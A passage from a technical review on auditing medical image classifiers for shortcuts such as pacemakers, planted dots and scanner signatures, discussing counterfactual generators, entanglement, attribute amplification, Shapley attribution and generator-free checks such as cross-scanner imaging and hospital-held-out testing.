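For a patient with s = 1 and c = 1, and the classifier that uses only the disease sign, the interventional method gives the sign a credit of 1 and the cue 0. Under the observational method, knowing the cue alone raises the expected score to 0.9, because a strong cue usually means a strong sign. The cue therefore gets 0.9 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, an average of 0.45, and the sign gets the remaining 0.55. For the classifier that uses only the cue, the observational method gives the cue 0.55 and the sign 0.45.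 As with the counterfactual images, the observational values for a sound classifier are similar to those for one that depends on the shortcut.

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that the observational value confuses association with causation, and they recommended the interventional value for almost every use. Chen and colleagues cite Frye and colleagues for the opposing concern that breaking the correlation between features means running the model on impossible inputs, off the data manifold. Aas, Jullum and Løland shared this concern in risk management, warning that such inputs can lead to implausibly large credit for highly correlated features.

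Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the purpose, and support this with two experiments. In the first, they trained a model to predict which borrowers would default on a loan. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set the top features to their average values, one at a time. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster, because the observational ranking assigned importance to features that the model didn't use. An applicant who wants to change the bank's decision needs an explanation that is *true to the model*.

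The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. The researchers chose 40 genes at random, simulated a drug response that depended on them, and trained a model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. A biologist looking for genes to test cares little about which correlated gene the model used, so an explanation that is *true to the data* is more useful.

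An auditor is asking about the model, so by this reasoning the explanation should be true to the model. A class counterfactual from a confounded generator reflects both the model and the data, because the classifier determines the gradient but correlations in the data determine which features change with it. It could still be informative when the cue is a proxy. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict mortality without body mass index, and the observational values still assigned importance to the index because it correlates with features the model uses. They suggest that this could help reveal when a model depends indirectly on a sensitive characteristic that its developers left out.

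O'Shaughnessy and colleagues nonetheless make a serious case for staying on the manifold. They argue that an explanation is meaningful only if it describes combinations of features that occur naturally, and give the example of a loan applicant who is told that a negative number of late payments would have secured the loan. An auditor can break a correlation without leaving the manifold by asking for images that are rare but possible. Some patients, for example, have a pacemaker and a heart of normal size. In the two-feature example, about 1% of patients with an average disease sign have a cue at least one unit above average. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a similar compromise for Shapley values, which breaks the correlation but uses only realistic combinations. The compromise fails when the correlation is perfect, because the data then contain no example of one feature without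 the other.

Researchers sometimes present entangled changes as a strength. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, trained a network to shift GAN codes so that a chosen facial attribute changes. Other attributes changed as well, which they take as a sign that the network samples from a more realistic distribution. Yet they use the resulting images to estimate how often an attribute is necessary for the classifier's decision, scored as the share of positive decisions that would turn negative if the attribute changed. If making a man balder also makes him look older, the score for baldness includes the effect of age. The score can then reasonably describe how the classifier treats people who are typically bald, but it can't show whether the classifier responds to baldness itself.

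### The planted-dot studies

Two studies planted a black dot in chest X-rays to see what counterfactuals do with an obvious confound. The first came from Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, who put a dot with a radius of 9 pixels at the centre of most X-rays that showed pneumonia and a few that did not. (They give the share of sick images with a dot as 90%, although their image counts imply 78%. For healthy images the counts give 10%.)

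They trained one classifier in the standard way and another with Group-DRO, a method that treats sick and healthy patients with and without the dot as four separate groups, so that the classifier cannot do well by serving only the large ones. For each classifier they then trained a GAN to turn sick X-rays into healthy ones and the reverse. To measure what happened to the dot, they introduced the *spurious correlation latching score*,

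SCLS = |d(x) − d(x′)|

where d is the output of a separate dot detector, x is the original and x′ the counterfactual. The average was 0.80 for the standard classifier and 0.12 for the Group-DRO classifier. In a second data set, with real medical devices as the confound and fluid around the lung as the disease, the scores were 0.76 and 0.22. Similarity to the original and the change in the classifier's output were nearly the same for both classifiers, so the usual scores would have missed the difference.

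These results show that generators tend to entangle correlated features but do not always do so. Both GANs learned from the same confounded X-rays, and part of their training rewarded images that resembled real sick or healthy ones, including their dots. Yet the GAN for the Group-DRO classifier mostly left the dot unchanged. A dot is probably an easy case, because it can appear or vanish without changing the lungs, and the training also penalised unnecessary changes.

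The SCLS, however, measures how much the cue changes in the image, which only indirectly reflects how much the classifier relies on it. In the two-feature example, the cue changes by 0.9 for a classifier that ignores it and by 1 for one that uses only the cue. The score of 0.80 is convincing mainly because Kumar and colleagues could compare it with a second classifier's score of 0.12. The 0.22 for medical devices is harder to interpret because it could reflect some remaining reliance, entanglement in the GAN, or errors by the device detector, whose AUC was only 0.82.

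Kumar and colleagues changed the classifier in order to get counterfactuals that show disease. Fathi, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoDEx*, leave the biased classifier as it is and steer the generator instead. Their method guides a diffusion model with the gradient of

L = λ_c L_class + λ_d L_det + λ_p L_perc

The first and last terms work as in DiME. The middle term comes from a detector of the confound and penalises the image if the detector's output changes. If the classifier's gradient points towards erasing the dot, the detector's gradient opposes it, and the search has to flip the class by changing something else.

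The disease in these experiments was fluid around the lung, and the confound was again a planted dot or real support devices.

| Confound | Detector used in the search | Flip rate | Counterfactuals that kept the detector's answer | SCLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot | No | 90% | 26% | 0.74 |
| Dot | Yes | 100% | 98% | 0.06 |
| Support devices | No | 97% | 76% | 0.20 |
| Support devices | Yes | 89% | 99% | 0.07 |

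In Fathi and colleagues' examples, the search without the detector only adds or removes dots, while DeCoDEx changes the lower corners of the lungs, where fluid collects. The lung changes are useful to a clinician who wants to see what the disease looks like in a particular patient, because erasing a dot or a tube doesn't show that.

The same images would badly mislead an auditor. The classifier trained on the dotted X-rays was close to being a dot detector. It recognised 97% of sick patients with a dot but only 2.2% of those without one, and it correctly cleared only 8% of healthy patients with a dot. Yet every DeCoDEx counterfactual flipped its answer, and almost all of them kept the dot, so someone who saw only these images could easily conclude that the classifier relies on the lungs.

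The two-feature example shows why. With the cue held fixed, the search changes the image along (1, 0) whatever the classifier's weights, as long as w₁ is not exactly zero. If w = (0.05, 1), the disease sign must rise by 20 units to match the effect of one unit of the cue. In a linear model, the size of that change would reveal the problem. In the experiment it did not, because the average pixel difference was about the same with the detector (0.036) as without it (0.038). Faint changes elsewhere may also have contributed to the flips, since Fathi and colleagues list small alterations throughout the image as a limitation of the method.

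An auditor can still use DeCoDEx after running the search without the detector. If the dot disappears in that unrestricted search, the auditor has a reason to test it separately. Blocking the dot in another run then shows what else can flip the classifier, much as SCE's lock does. The detector only blocks cues that someone has already identified, so an unknown shortcut may appear in the images once the known one is blocked.

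### Attribute amplification

Generators can also change features together for reasons unrelated to correlations in the data. The deep structural causal model of De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues needed further training, with separate predictors used to check the edited X-rays, before its edits took full effect. Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues found in *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation* (2024) that after this training, changing a patient's sex also tended to make a sick patient look sicker and a healthy one healthier, although the assumed causal diagram has no link between sex and disease. They call this side effect *attribute amplification*.

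The training target causes this amplification. Suppose an X-ray shows a little fluid around the lung and the disease predictor gives it a probability of 0.65. The patient's label is "diseased", so training pushes the predictor's output towards 1 even when the edit is supposed to change only the patient's sex or race. Attributes that should stay the same therefore become easier to detect. The disease predictor's AUC rose from 0.942 on real X-rays to 0.978 on X-rays with the sex changed. After edits to disease, the AUC for race rose from 0.938 to 0.973.

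Xia and colleagues address this by using the predictor's output on the original image as the target for every attribute that the edit should not affect. In the example, the target for disease would be 0.65 instead of 1. This lowered the AUC for disease to 0.945 after edits to sex, and the AUC for race to 0.938 after edits to disease, while the intended changes remained about as easy to detect.

Diffusion models have a similar problem with a different cause. Many of them use *classifier-free guidance*, which runs the denoising network with and without the list of attributes a and exaggerates the difference:

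ε_guided = ε(x_t) + ω [ε(x_t | a) − ε(x_t)]

A weight ω above 1 makes the edit more visible, but it also exaggerates every attribute on the list, including those that should stay the same. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) shows a mammogram in which an edit to breast density also increased the number of circular skin markers. An auditor who used such images to test whether a cancer classifier relies on density would also be measuring its response to the markers.

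Their solution gives each group of attributes its own weight, so that the guidance can be strong for the attribute being edited and weak for the rest. When sex was edited in chest X-rays, the change in AUC for attributes that should have stayed the same fell from 10.7 percentage points with a single weight to 0.6 with separate weights. The causal model with the 2024 remedy still showed a change of 5.7 points. However, the method assumes that the groups are independent given the noisy image, and the researchers advise putting strongly entangled attributes in the same group. A pacemaker and an enlarged heart would then share a weight, so the method would do little to separate the pair that an auditor most needs to separate.

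If an edit to sex amplifies apparent disease status, making sick patients look sicker and healthy ones healthier, a sound disease classifier will score the sick higher and the healthy lower. The mean absolute change in score will make the classifier appear to rely on sex, while the signed changes may cancel out over a balanced test set. Calculating the signed change separately for sick and healthy patients would reveal the pattern.

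### Remedies

**Balanced generator data.** The most direct remedy is to train the generator on images in which the cue and the disease are uncorrelated. Partial balancing also helps. In the two-feature example, reducing the correlation from 0.9 to 0.5 widens the angle between the two classifiers' images from 6° to 37°.

Balancing requires labels for the cue and enough images of the rare combinations of cue and class. The dotted pneumonia data contain 15,790 images, but only 883 of them show a healthy patient with a dot. Cutting all four groups to that size would leave 3,532 images, or 22% of the total, and a generator trained on less data may produce worse images. Balancing one cue also leaves the others unchanged, and an auditor looking for an unknown shortcut doesn't know which cue to balance. The generator could instead be trained on images from another hospital, but O'Shaughnessy and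 colleagues point out that an explanation reveals only the aspects of the generator's training data that matter to the classifier.

For their medical images, Weng and colleagues trained the cue editor only on diseased cases, so that the detector would not learn to associate the disease with the cue. But among diseased patients, the sicker ones may still be more likely to have a pacemaker. In the two-feature example, keeping only patients with an above-average disease sign lowers the correlation from 0.9 to 0.78. The restriction also applies only to the guidance, so a diffusion model trained on all patients may still shrink the heart when it fills in the area where the pacemaker was.

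A mask prevents changes outside a chosen region, regardless of which correlations the generator has learned. *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (2024) edits photographs of people, using automatic masks to limit changes to the region that defines the attribute being edited. When these images were used to measure bias in a model with a known bias, the results were closer to those from real photographs than results from other editing methods were.

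FastDiME removes small stray changes with a mask derived from the edit itself. But if the generator shrinks the heart while removing the pacemaker, the mask will include the heart because it has changed too. Only a mask based on the cue's location can prevent that, and such a mask has the same limits as RadEdit's.

**Disentangled latents.** Generators with disentangled latents, such as DiVE's, usually get them by rewarding coordinates that are statistically independent. A disease sign and a cue with a correlation of 0.9 are not independent, so a generator that meets this goal cannot have one coordinate for each. It has to use other coordinates, and the data don't determine which. For example, both of these linear generators reproduce the two-feature data exactly:

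- s = z₁ and c = 0.9z₁ + 0.44z₂
- s = 0.9z₁ + 0.44z₂ and c = z₁

In the first generator, changing z₂ alters only the cue, which is what an auditor needs to test it. In the second, changing z₂ alters only the disease sign. Training does not favor either generator, or any of the countless mixtures of the two. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge, for their own method DiVE, that the true factors cannot be identified in general and that they rely on built-in assumptions of the model that have worked well in practice. Labels for the cue can be used to choose between the generators. Choosing better coordinates does not improve the gradient search, because J Jᵀ is the same for both generators. It helps only when one coordinate, or one group of coordinates, is moved at a time.

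None of these remedies guarantees that the edit changes only the cue, so the auditor should measure what else changed. The auditor can run a separate disease predictor on the image before and after the edit, but that predictor must not rely on the same shortcut. If it learned from confounded X-rays, its disease score may fall when the pacemaker is removed even though the heart is unchanged, and the auditor would reject a good edit. Training the predictor on balanced data reduces this risk, and a radiologist can check the heart directly in a sample of images.

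## Scanner and device cues that the generator does not reproduce

A generator that changes too little can hide a shortcut, whereas an entangled one, which changes too much, can make a sound classifier look biased. Suppose a classifier recognises disease partly by a trace that one scanner leaves in all its images. If the generator cannot reproduce that trace, or varies it only slightly, the counterfactuals will show some other change and the auditor will have no reason to suspect the scanner. Device signatures are especially easy to miss because the filtering that keeps adversarial noise out of a counterfactual also suppresses real but faint differences between scanners.

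### A faint trace behind half of the score

Take another example in which an image consists of two numbers. The first, x₁, is a visible feature such as the width of the heart, with a standard deviation of 1 across the data. The second, x₂, is the strength of a scanner trace, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The two are uncorrelated, and the classifier's score is

f = x₁ + 100 · x₂

A change of one standard deviation in either number changes the score by 1, so the classifier relies on both equally.

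A linear flow with x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = 0.01 · z₂ reproduces these data exactly. Its singular values are 1 for the heart and 0.01 for the trace. A step in its latent space multiplies each part of the pixel gradient, (1, 100), by the square of the matching singular value, so the image moves in the direction (1, 0.01). This is one standard deviation of each feature, and each supplies half of the rise in the score, so the flow represents the classifier correctly. But the trace changes 100 times less than the heart, and a person comparing the two images will see only the change in the heart.

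Here is what three kinds of search do to raise the score by 2:

| Search | Change in x₁ | Change in x₂ | Share of the rise due to the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradient | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 99.99% |
| Exact flow | 1 | 0.01 | 50% |
| Generator that cannot draw the trace | 2 | 0 | 0% |

If the generator never learned the trace, the counterfactual has to change the heart twice as much, and the heart appears to explain the whole decision. The auditor would then conclude that the classifier uses sound medical evidence.

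The pixel search finds the trace, but its result looks like an adversarial example because an invisible change has flipped the class. Unlike adversarial noise, the trace is a real property of the images and may predict the label, but nobody could tell the two apart by eye. In a real image with thousands of pixels, the gradient would also mix the trace with many meaningless patterns.

A fainter trace can matter just as much to the classifier. If the trace's standard deviation is δ and the classifier's weight on it is 1/δ, the exact flow moves the image by (1, δ), and the trace supplies half of the rise. As δ shrinks, the movement along the trace goes to zero, in line with Theorem 1 of Dombrowski and colleagues, but the classifier relies on the trace as much as before. They suggest thinking of the thickness of the data layer as noise inherent in the data, but in an audit, part of that noise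 may identify the scanner.

The example assumes that the classifier has learned a very large weight for a very faint feature. Networks often learn strong features more easily than faint ones, so many traces will never become shortcuts. However, research on tumour slides shows that networks can easily learn to recognise where an image came from.

### Hospital signatures in slides and X-rays

Howard and colleagues list many sources of a hospital's signature on a slide. Laboratories preserve tissue in different ways and use different stain recipes and staining times. Their scanners differ in calibration, resolution and magnification, and the patients differ too.

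Howard and colleagues trained networks to identify the hospital that submitted a slide to The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection. The average AUC for telling one hospital from the rest ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across six cancer types. A network given the patients' clinical data instead of the slides averaged only 0.623, so recorded differences between patients explain little of this success.

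To compare technical and biological causes, Howard and colleagues took 69 breast cancer slides from one hospital and trained networks to pick out 23 target slides. In some runs, more of the target tumours lacked oestrogen receptors, a biological difference. In others, they added an artificial staining artefact to the targets. When every target had the artefact, the AUC was 1.00, and it stayed at 0.934 or above after *stain normalisation*, which adjusts slides to a common colour range. These figures resemble those for real hospitals, and they conclude that technical differences are the main reason networks can identify hospitals. The evidence is indirect, because one artificial artefact and one receptor cannot represent all the ways hospitals differ.

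Newer encoders have the same problem. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues tested 20 pathology foundation models in 2025 and found robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877, with no model fully robust to differences between medical centres. Models trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692). Kömen and colleagues also combined stain normalisation with a statistical correction of the encoders' outputs, but performance still dropped across centres. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes their benchmark, PathoROB, as covering 28 biological classes from 34 centres.

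In radiography, which machine is used often depends on the circumstances of care. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, studied a network that could use information about the patient and the care process as well as the fracture. In the mammograms studied by Tsue and colleagues, one scanner's exams showed cancer more often than another's. A classifier could use a scanner's signature in the image to help predict cancer in such cases, even with no visible object, such as a pacemaker, for a counterfactual to remove.

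### Traces lost in compression

An autoencoder tends to learn to keep the information that most reduces its reconstruction error. In the two-number example, leaving out the heart would add 1 to the average squared error, while leaving out the trace would add only 0.0001. A generator can therefore reconstruct images almost perfectly and still discard half of what the classifier uses.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* shows how this loss grows under *acquisition shift*, a change in the scanners, imaging protocols or processing that produced the images. Its generator, RadCF, applies flow matching to an autoencoder's codes. The researchers trained RadCF on X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection and adapted it to the NIH collection. They then encoded and decoded NIH images without editing them, and measured the perceptual difference between input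 and output:

| What the researchers adapted | Perceptual difference on NIH images |
|---|---|
| Part of the flow | 0.092 |
| The whole flow | 0.106 |
| Part of the flow, and the autoencoder | 0.015 |

Training the flow further did not help, so the autoencoder must have caused most of the loss. The errors were concentrated around the lungs. On CheXpert images, where the equipment had not changed, adapting the autoencoder made almost no difference (0.025 with adaptation, 0.024 without).

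Training the generator on another hospital's images is one remedy for entanglement, but the generator may then fail to reproduce cues from the local scanners. Adapting it to local images fixes the reconstruction but may bring back the local correlation. A small, balanced set of local images could be a workable compromise. With only 5% of the NIH images, adapted RadCF changed the view in 99.3% of cases, compared with 68.4% for a model trained from scratch on the same images. The experiment did not test whether balancing that 5% would prevent entanglement.

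Realism scores do not reveal this kind of loss. RadCF scored highest for realism among the four generators compared after edits to the view. But when the researchers changed the view and then changed it back, RadCF's result differed from the original by 0.116, compared with 0.048 for a flow that works directly on pixels. They note that no later step can recover detail the encoder has discarded.

Even a perceptual difference of 0.015 does not show that the scanner signature survived, because the measure reflects what people notice. For a more direct test, the auditor can train a scanner classifier on real images and run it on the autoencoder's reconstructions. If its accuracy falls, the autoencoder has removed or altered at least some of the signature. Training a second scanner classifier on the reconstructions shows whether any usable signature remains. Published tests of this kind seem to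 be rare. The audited classifier may use a different part of the signature than the scanner classifier does, so the auditor still needs to run the general reconstruction check with the audited classifier.

Shrinking the images causes a similar loss. Reducing a mammogram from 3,000 pixels in height to 224 for the generator removes any pattern that repeats more often than about once every 27 original pixels. This matters if the audited classifier works on larger images than the generator. If both use 224-pixel images, the classifier cannot rely on the missing detail either.

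In a diffusion model, the added noise can also hide a trace. Suppose a scanner adds a fixed pattern with a strength of 0.01 at every pixel, and the auditor noises the image until a_τ = 0.5. The pattern's strength falls to 0.007. Averaged over a patch of 20 × 20 pixels, the noise is about 0.035, which hides the pattern. Averaged over a whole 224 × 224 image, the noise is only about 0.003, so the pattern remains detectable in principle, but the denoiser can preserve it only if it has learned to combine evidence from the entire image.

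### Traces that survive but cannot be seen

Even when a generator reproduces the signature accurately and changes it by the right amount, like the exact flow in the example, the auditor may not notice the change. Stain normalisation gives an idea of how much of a signature can be invisible. Howard and colleagues' map of how their network arranged breast cancer slides showed a clear gradient between the colours of the two standard stains. After normalisation the gradient was much less clear, yet the average AUC for identifying the hospital stayed above 0.85 for every cancer type and every normalisation method. The hospital easiest to separate from the others before normalisation was still the easiest afterwards.

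Texture probably accounts for some of what remains. Howard and colleagues compared simple colour statistics, such as the average amount of red, with texture statistics, which describe how the values of neighbouring pixels are related. After the breast cancer slides were normalised, every texture statistic differed more between hospitals than any colour statistic did. A pathologist comparing two versions of a slide could easily miss a slight change in texture, though they would readily notice a change from purple to pink.

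The auditor should therefore measure the change as well as look at it. One way is to split the difference between the counterfactual and the original, Δ = x′ − x, into a coarse part and a fine part:

Δ_coarse = blur(Δ) and Δ_fine = Δ − Δ_coarse

The auditor adds each part to the original separately and runs the classifier on both results. If the fine part alone produces much of the change in output, the visible change does not fully explain it. In the two-number example, adding only the change in the trace raises the score by 1, half of the total. Real classifiers are not linear, so the two effects need not add up to the total. The fine part may be ordinary adversarial noise rather than a scanner's signature. Adding the fine part from one patient's counterfactual to other patients' images helps distinguish the two. A scanner's signature should have a similar effect on many images, though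 some adversarial patterns also transfer.

File formats can interfere with this test. If one unit in the example corresponds to 20 grey levels, the trace changes by 0.2 of a level, and saving the counterfactual as an ordinary 8-bit image rounds that change away. The auditor should keep the generator's unrounded output and check whether the classifier assigns the saved file the same class.

### Scanners with no realistic images between them

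A trace can also be hard to change because real images contain only a few distinct versions of it. Suppose the trace in the example stays within about 0.0001 of −0.01 for one scanner and of +0.01 for the other. Its overall standard deviation is still about 0.01, and switching scanners changes the score by 2.

A flow that reproduces these data perfectly has to map nearly all of its latent space into two narrow bands. For a typical image in one band, a step that changes the heart value by 1 changes the trace value by only a few millionths. The trace then accounts for less than 0.1% of the change in score, compared with half when its values were evenly spread. The search does not reach the other scanner's band, and to do so it would have to cross a gap of images that neither scanner could have produced.

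Evidence of such grouping comes mainly from encoders. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* introduced the *robustness index*, which compares how many of an image's nearest neighbours in an encoder's embedding space show the same biological class with how many come from the same medical centre. A value above 1 means that biology affects which images are close together more than the centre does. Only one of the ten encoders in that study scored above 1, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*. Encoder rankings seem fairly stable, since Grisi and colleagues, using their own robustness measure, found similar rankings of 20 models on three benchmarks (a correlation of about 0.90).

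*Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) adds a score based on the silhouette index, a standard measure of how tightly points cluster. It groups the images by centre, so a lower score is better. This score is closer to the auditor's question, because an encoder can carry information about the centre without separating the centres into distinct clusters.

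A separate generator may not have the same clusters in its latent space as an encoder, so the encoder's clusters matter most for methods such as DiDAE, which edits an encoder's embeddings directly. With other generators, the auditor can check for clusters by encoding images from two scanners and decoding points on the straight line between their codes. If a scanner classifier's prediction changes abruptly along the line and the images near the change look wrong, a gradual search is unlikely to find the scanner cue. The auditor then has to specify which scanner's images the generator should produce.

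### Cues that masks and distance penalties exclude

A device signature usually covers the whole image, so masks like those of RadEdit and FastDiME tend to exclude it. RadCF makes the same point about other global differences, such as a change of view.

Distance penalties can have the same effect without a mask. For example, removing a pacemaker might change 30 × 30 pixels by 0.5 each, while removing a scanner trace might change every pixel of a 224 × 224 image by 0.01.

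| Penalty | Removing the pacemaker | Removing the scanner trace |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes | 450 | 502 |
| Sum of squared changes | 225 | 5 |

If the search penalizes absolute changes, an invisible shift in brightness incurs a slightly larger penalty than removing a pacemaker. With squared changes, the penalty for the shift is almost zero. The choice between these two common penalties can therefore determine which cue appears in the images, even if the classifier relies equally on both. Running the search with each penalty shows whether the result depends on that choice.

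Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, say that older methods such as ACE, DiME and FastDiME are biased towards features that occupy few pixels. They suggest this partly explains why counterfactuals from these methods failed to correct a tumour classifier that relied on differences between hospitals. Their experiment does not isolate this bias from the other weaknesses they list, including searches that fail to converge and a lack of variety.

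### Scanner counterfactuals

When the images carry scanner labels, an auditor can train a generator that takes the scanner as an input, then use it to produce a version of an image as if it came from another scanner. Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*, built two such generators with a deep structural causal model. They trained one on PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays from two scanners, and the other on images from five scanners in EMBED, a US collection of mammograms.

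In tests with scanner classifiers trained on real images, the PadChest counterfactuals fooled the classifier 94% of the time and the EMBED ones 77%. An earlier paper by Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), *Counterfactual contrastive learning*, reports 95% and 80% for the same tests. EMBED is harder because over 90% of its images come from a single scanner, and each of the other four in the training set accounts for less than 5%.

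The generators did not train against the scanner classifiers, so the images are unlikely to be adversarial examples tailored to those classifiers. The edits evidently changed something that distinguishes the scanners. But if a classifier relies on one cue, changing that cue can fool it even when the rest of the scanner's signature stays the same.

In PadChest, some images from one of the two scanners have text printed on them, and images from the other do not. The generator removes or adds this text when it changes an image's scanner. The scanner classifier meant to validate the edit could use the text as a shortcut. It would then classify the edited image as coming from the new scanner even if the contrast and grain had not changed.

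The generator's formula also preserves part of the original scanner's signature. As in the chest X-ray model of De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, an edit replaces the old scanner in a with the new one in ã, and keeps ε, the part of the image that the decoder's output μ did not capture. Roschewitz and colleagues fixed the spread σ at a constant value, so it cancels:

x̃ = μ(z, ã) + σ · ε = x + μ(z, ã) − μ(z, a)

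The counterfactual is thus the original image plus the difference between two decoder outputs. Any detail the decoder cannot reproduce, such as the exact grain of the original scanner, remains unchanged in the counterfactual, even though the image is supposed to come from another scanner.

This also undermines the usual reconstruction check. If the scanner stays the same, the two decoder outputs are identical and the formula returns the original exactly, however much detail the decoder misses. The auditor should instead test whether the scanner and the diagnosis are still recognisable from μ(z, a) without the remainder.

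The images are also small, at 224 × 224 pixels for the X-rays and 224 × 192 for the mammograms, so the test does not cover traces that exist only at full resolution.

Roschewitz and colleagues created these images to train encoders, and the results give further evidence of how complete the edits were. Standard contrastive training teaches an encoder to give similar embeddings to two versions of an image altered by, for example, cropping and brightness changes. Their version, CF-SimCLR, pairs each real image with a counterfactual that simulates another scanner, which should teach the encoder to ignore the scanner.

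They then tried to predict the scanner from the mammography encoders' embeddings, using up to 1,000 test images per scanner. They reduced each embedding to 16 numbers and fitted a linear classifier. Its balanced accuracy was 85% for the standard encoder and 68% for CF-SimCLR. Adding the counterfactuals to the training set without pairing them did not make the scanner harder to predict (87%).

The drop to 68% is good evidence that the counterfactuals changed a real part of the signature, but 68% is still far above chance, which is about 20% with five scanners. If the edits had replaced the whole signature, we would expect the encoder to retain less of it. The figure could also be this high because contrastive training did not remove every difference within a pair, or because the scanners served different patients. In a two-dimensional map of the CF-SimCLR embeddings, the only separate cluster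 was breasts with implants.

The encoders also became more useful on scanners with few training images. When Roschewitz and colleagues trained a pneumonia classifier on the PadChest encoder's embeddings of 3,249 labelled X-rays, CF-SimCLR improved the AUC by 2.5 percentage points for one scanner and 0.6 for the other. On mammograms from Vietnam, which neither the generator nor the encoder had been trained on, breast density classification improved by 4 to 6 points when labels were scarce. An incomplete edit can thus be useful for training. In an audit, a large change in the classifier's output under a scanner counterfactual is evidence that it relies on the scanner, provided the edit changed nothing else, but a small change is not evidence that it doesn't, because the edit may have left some scanner cues in place.

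The edit may also change more than the scanner's appearance. The mammography model's causal diagram contains only the scanner and the image. Roschewitz and colleagues expect the model to store everything else about the patient in z and ε, which the edit keeps fixed. But if one scanner mostly served sicker patients, the generator could learn signs of illness as part of that scanner's appearance. In *Pixel-Level Counterfactual Contrastive Learning for Medical Image Segmentation*, Lafargue-Hauret, Mehta and colleagues (2026) also generate scanner counterfactuals from PadChest. They warn that their approach assumes a known causal diagram and counterfactuals that the observed data can determine, and that these assumptions may not hold in practice.

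A stricter test would be to train a new classifier to identify which scanner originally took an edited image. The auditor edits images from scanner A to look like scanner B images. For comparison, the auditor edits images from scanner B to look like scanner A images and then back again. Both sets are now meant to look like scanner B images, and both contain traces of the generator. If the new classifier can still tell the two sets apart in patients matched for age and disease, the edit probably left part of scanner A's signature in the images. The comparison is imperfect because the second set was edited twice and the first only once.

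### Checks that need no generator

Imaging the same subject on two scanners is the most direct test, because the images contain each scanner's whole signature, including the parts that no generator can reproduce. This is easiest in pathology, where a laboratory can scan the same glass slide on both machines. The tissue and stain stay the same, so any consistent change in the classifier's score comes from the scanning. The laboratory should also scan some slides twice on the same machine to measure how much the score varies without a change of scanner. This test cannot reveal reliance on a hospital's staining. Testing for that would require two hospitals to stain neighbouring sections of the same tissue.

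Radiographers cannot easily repeat an X-ray, because each exposure adds to the patient's radiation dose. Researchers can instead use existing pairs of X-rays from a patient's routine care, but the disease may have changed between the two dates. Test objects that imitate the body avoid both problems, although a classifier may respond differently to images of them than to images of real patients.

**Filtering by frequency.** Blurring removes an image's fine detail and leaves the coarse shapes. The auditor blurs images from two scanners by increasing amounts. At each level, the auditor records the difference in average score between the scanners for patients with the same diagnosis, and how well the classifier separates sick from healthy patients within each scanner. If the difference between scanners disappears while the classifier still recognises disease, fine detail probably caused it. If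 both decline together, the result is ambiguous, because the blur may have removed small signs of disease. Blurred images also differ from anything in the training data, so the auditor should run the same test on a reference model. Removing colour works similarly for slides. Greyscale conversion caused the largest drop in how well Howard and colleagues could predict the hospital, but the hospitals remained identifiable, so colour was only part of the signature.

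The auditor trains a simple model to predict the scanner from the classifier's features, which are the numbers in its last hidden layer. *Biased data, biased AI* describes a similar experiment on 8,579 slides from more than 140 institutions. Using the features of a network trained on everyday objects, the simple model identified the institution with 70% accuracy. Accuracy rose to more than 86% with the features of a network that had the same structure but was trained to recognise cancer types on slides from the same collection. We would expect this increase if the institution's signature had helped the network classify cancers, but training on tissue could also have made the network better at representing fine detail in general.

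If a simple model can accurately predict the scanner from the classifier's last layer, the classifier has access to that information but may not use it. To look for signs that it does, the auditor can compare patients with the same diagnosis and check whether their disease scores rise as their features become more typical of the suspected scanner. Differences in severity could also explain this pattern. If the simple model cannot predict the scanner at all, the classifier is much less likely to rely on the scanner's signature, but the model may have missed information that the network encodes in a complicated way.

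*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test how well networks trained on images from one group of hospitals work at another. An auditor who has images from many hospitals can run this kind of test without gathering new data, by putting all of each hospital's images in either the training set or the test set.

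Hospitals see different patients, so separating them can leave too few cases of a disease on one side of the split. Howard and colleagues use optimisation to assign whole hospitals to three groups so that each group contains nearly the same proportion of patients with each outcome. Their method balanced 32 of 58 outcomes perfectly, and all seven serious imbalances were in colorectal cancer, where fewer hospitals had contributed slides. The effect of separating the hospitals ranged from a gain of 0.042 in AUC to a loss of 0.291, so an average drop can hide a classifier that depends heavily on the hospital.

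Holding out scanners as well as hospitals helps isolate the effect of the device. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* tests classifiers for COVID-19 chest X-rays across two centres and several models of X-ray device. Holding out one machine within a single hospital keeps the population and procedures more constant, so a drop in accuracy is easier to attribute to the device. The comparison is still confounded if the hospital uses that machine for particular patients, such as a portable unit for those too ill to leave their beds.

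## Retraining on counterfactual images to confirm and remove a shortcut

Suppose hospital A supplied most of a data set's benign slides and hospital B most of the malignant ones, and an audit suggests that the classifier relies on hospital B's colours. The auditor can recolour benign slides from hospital A to match hospital B's, label them benign, and train the classifier further on them. If the colours caused the classifier's mistakes, it should then misclassify fewer real benign slides from hospital B.

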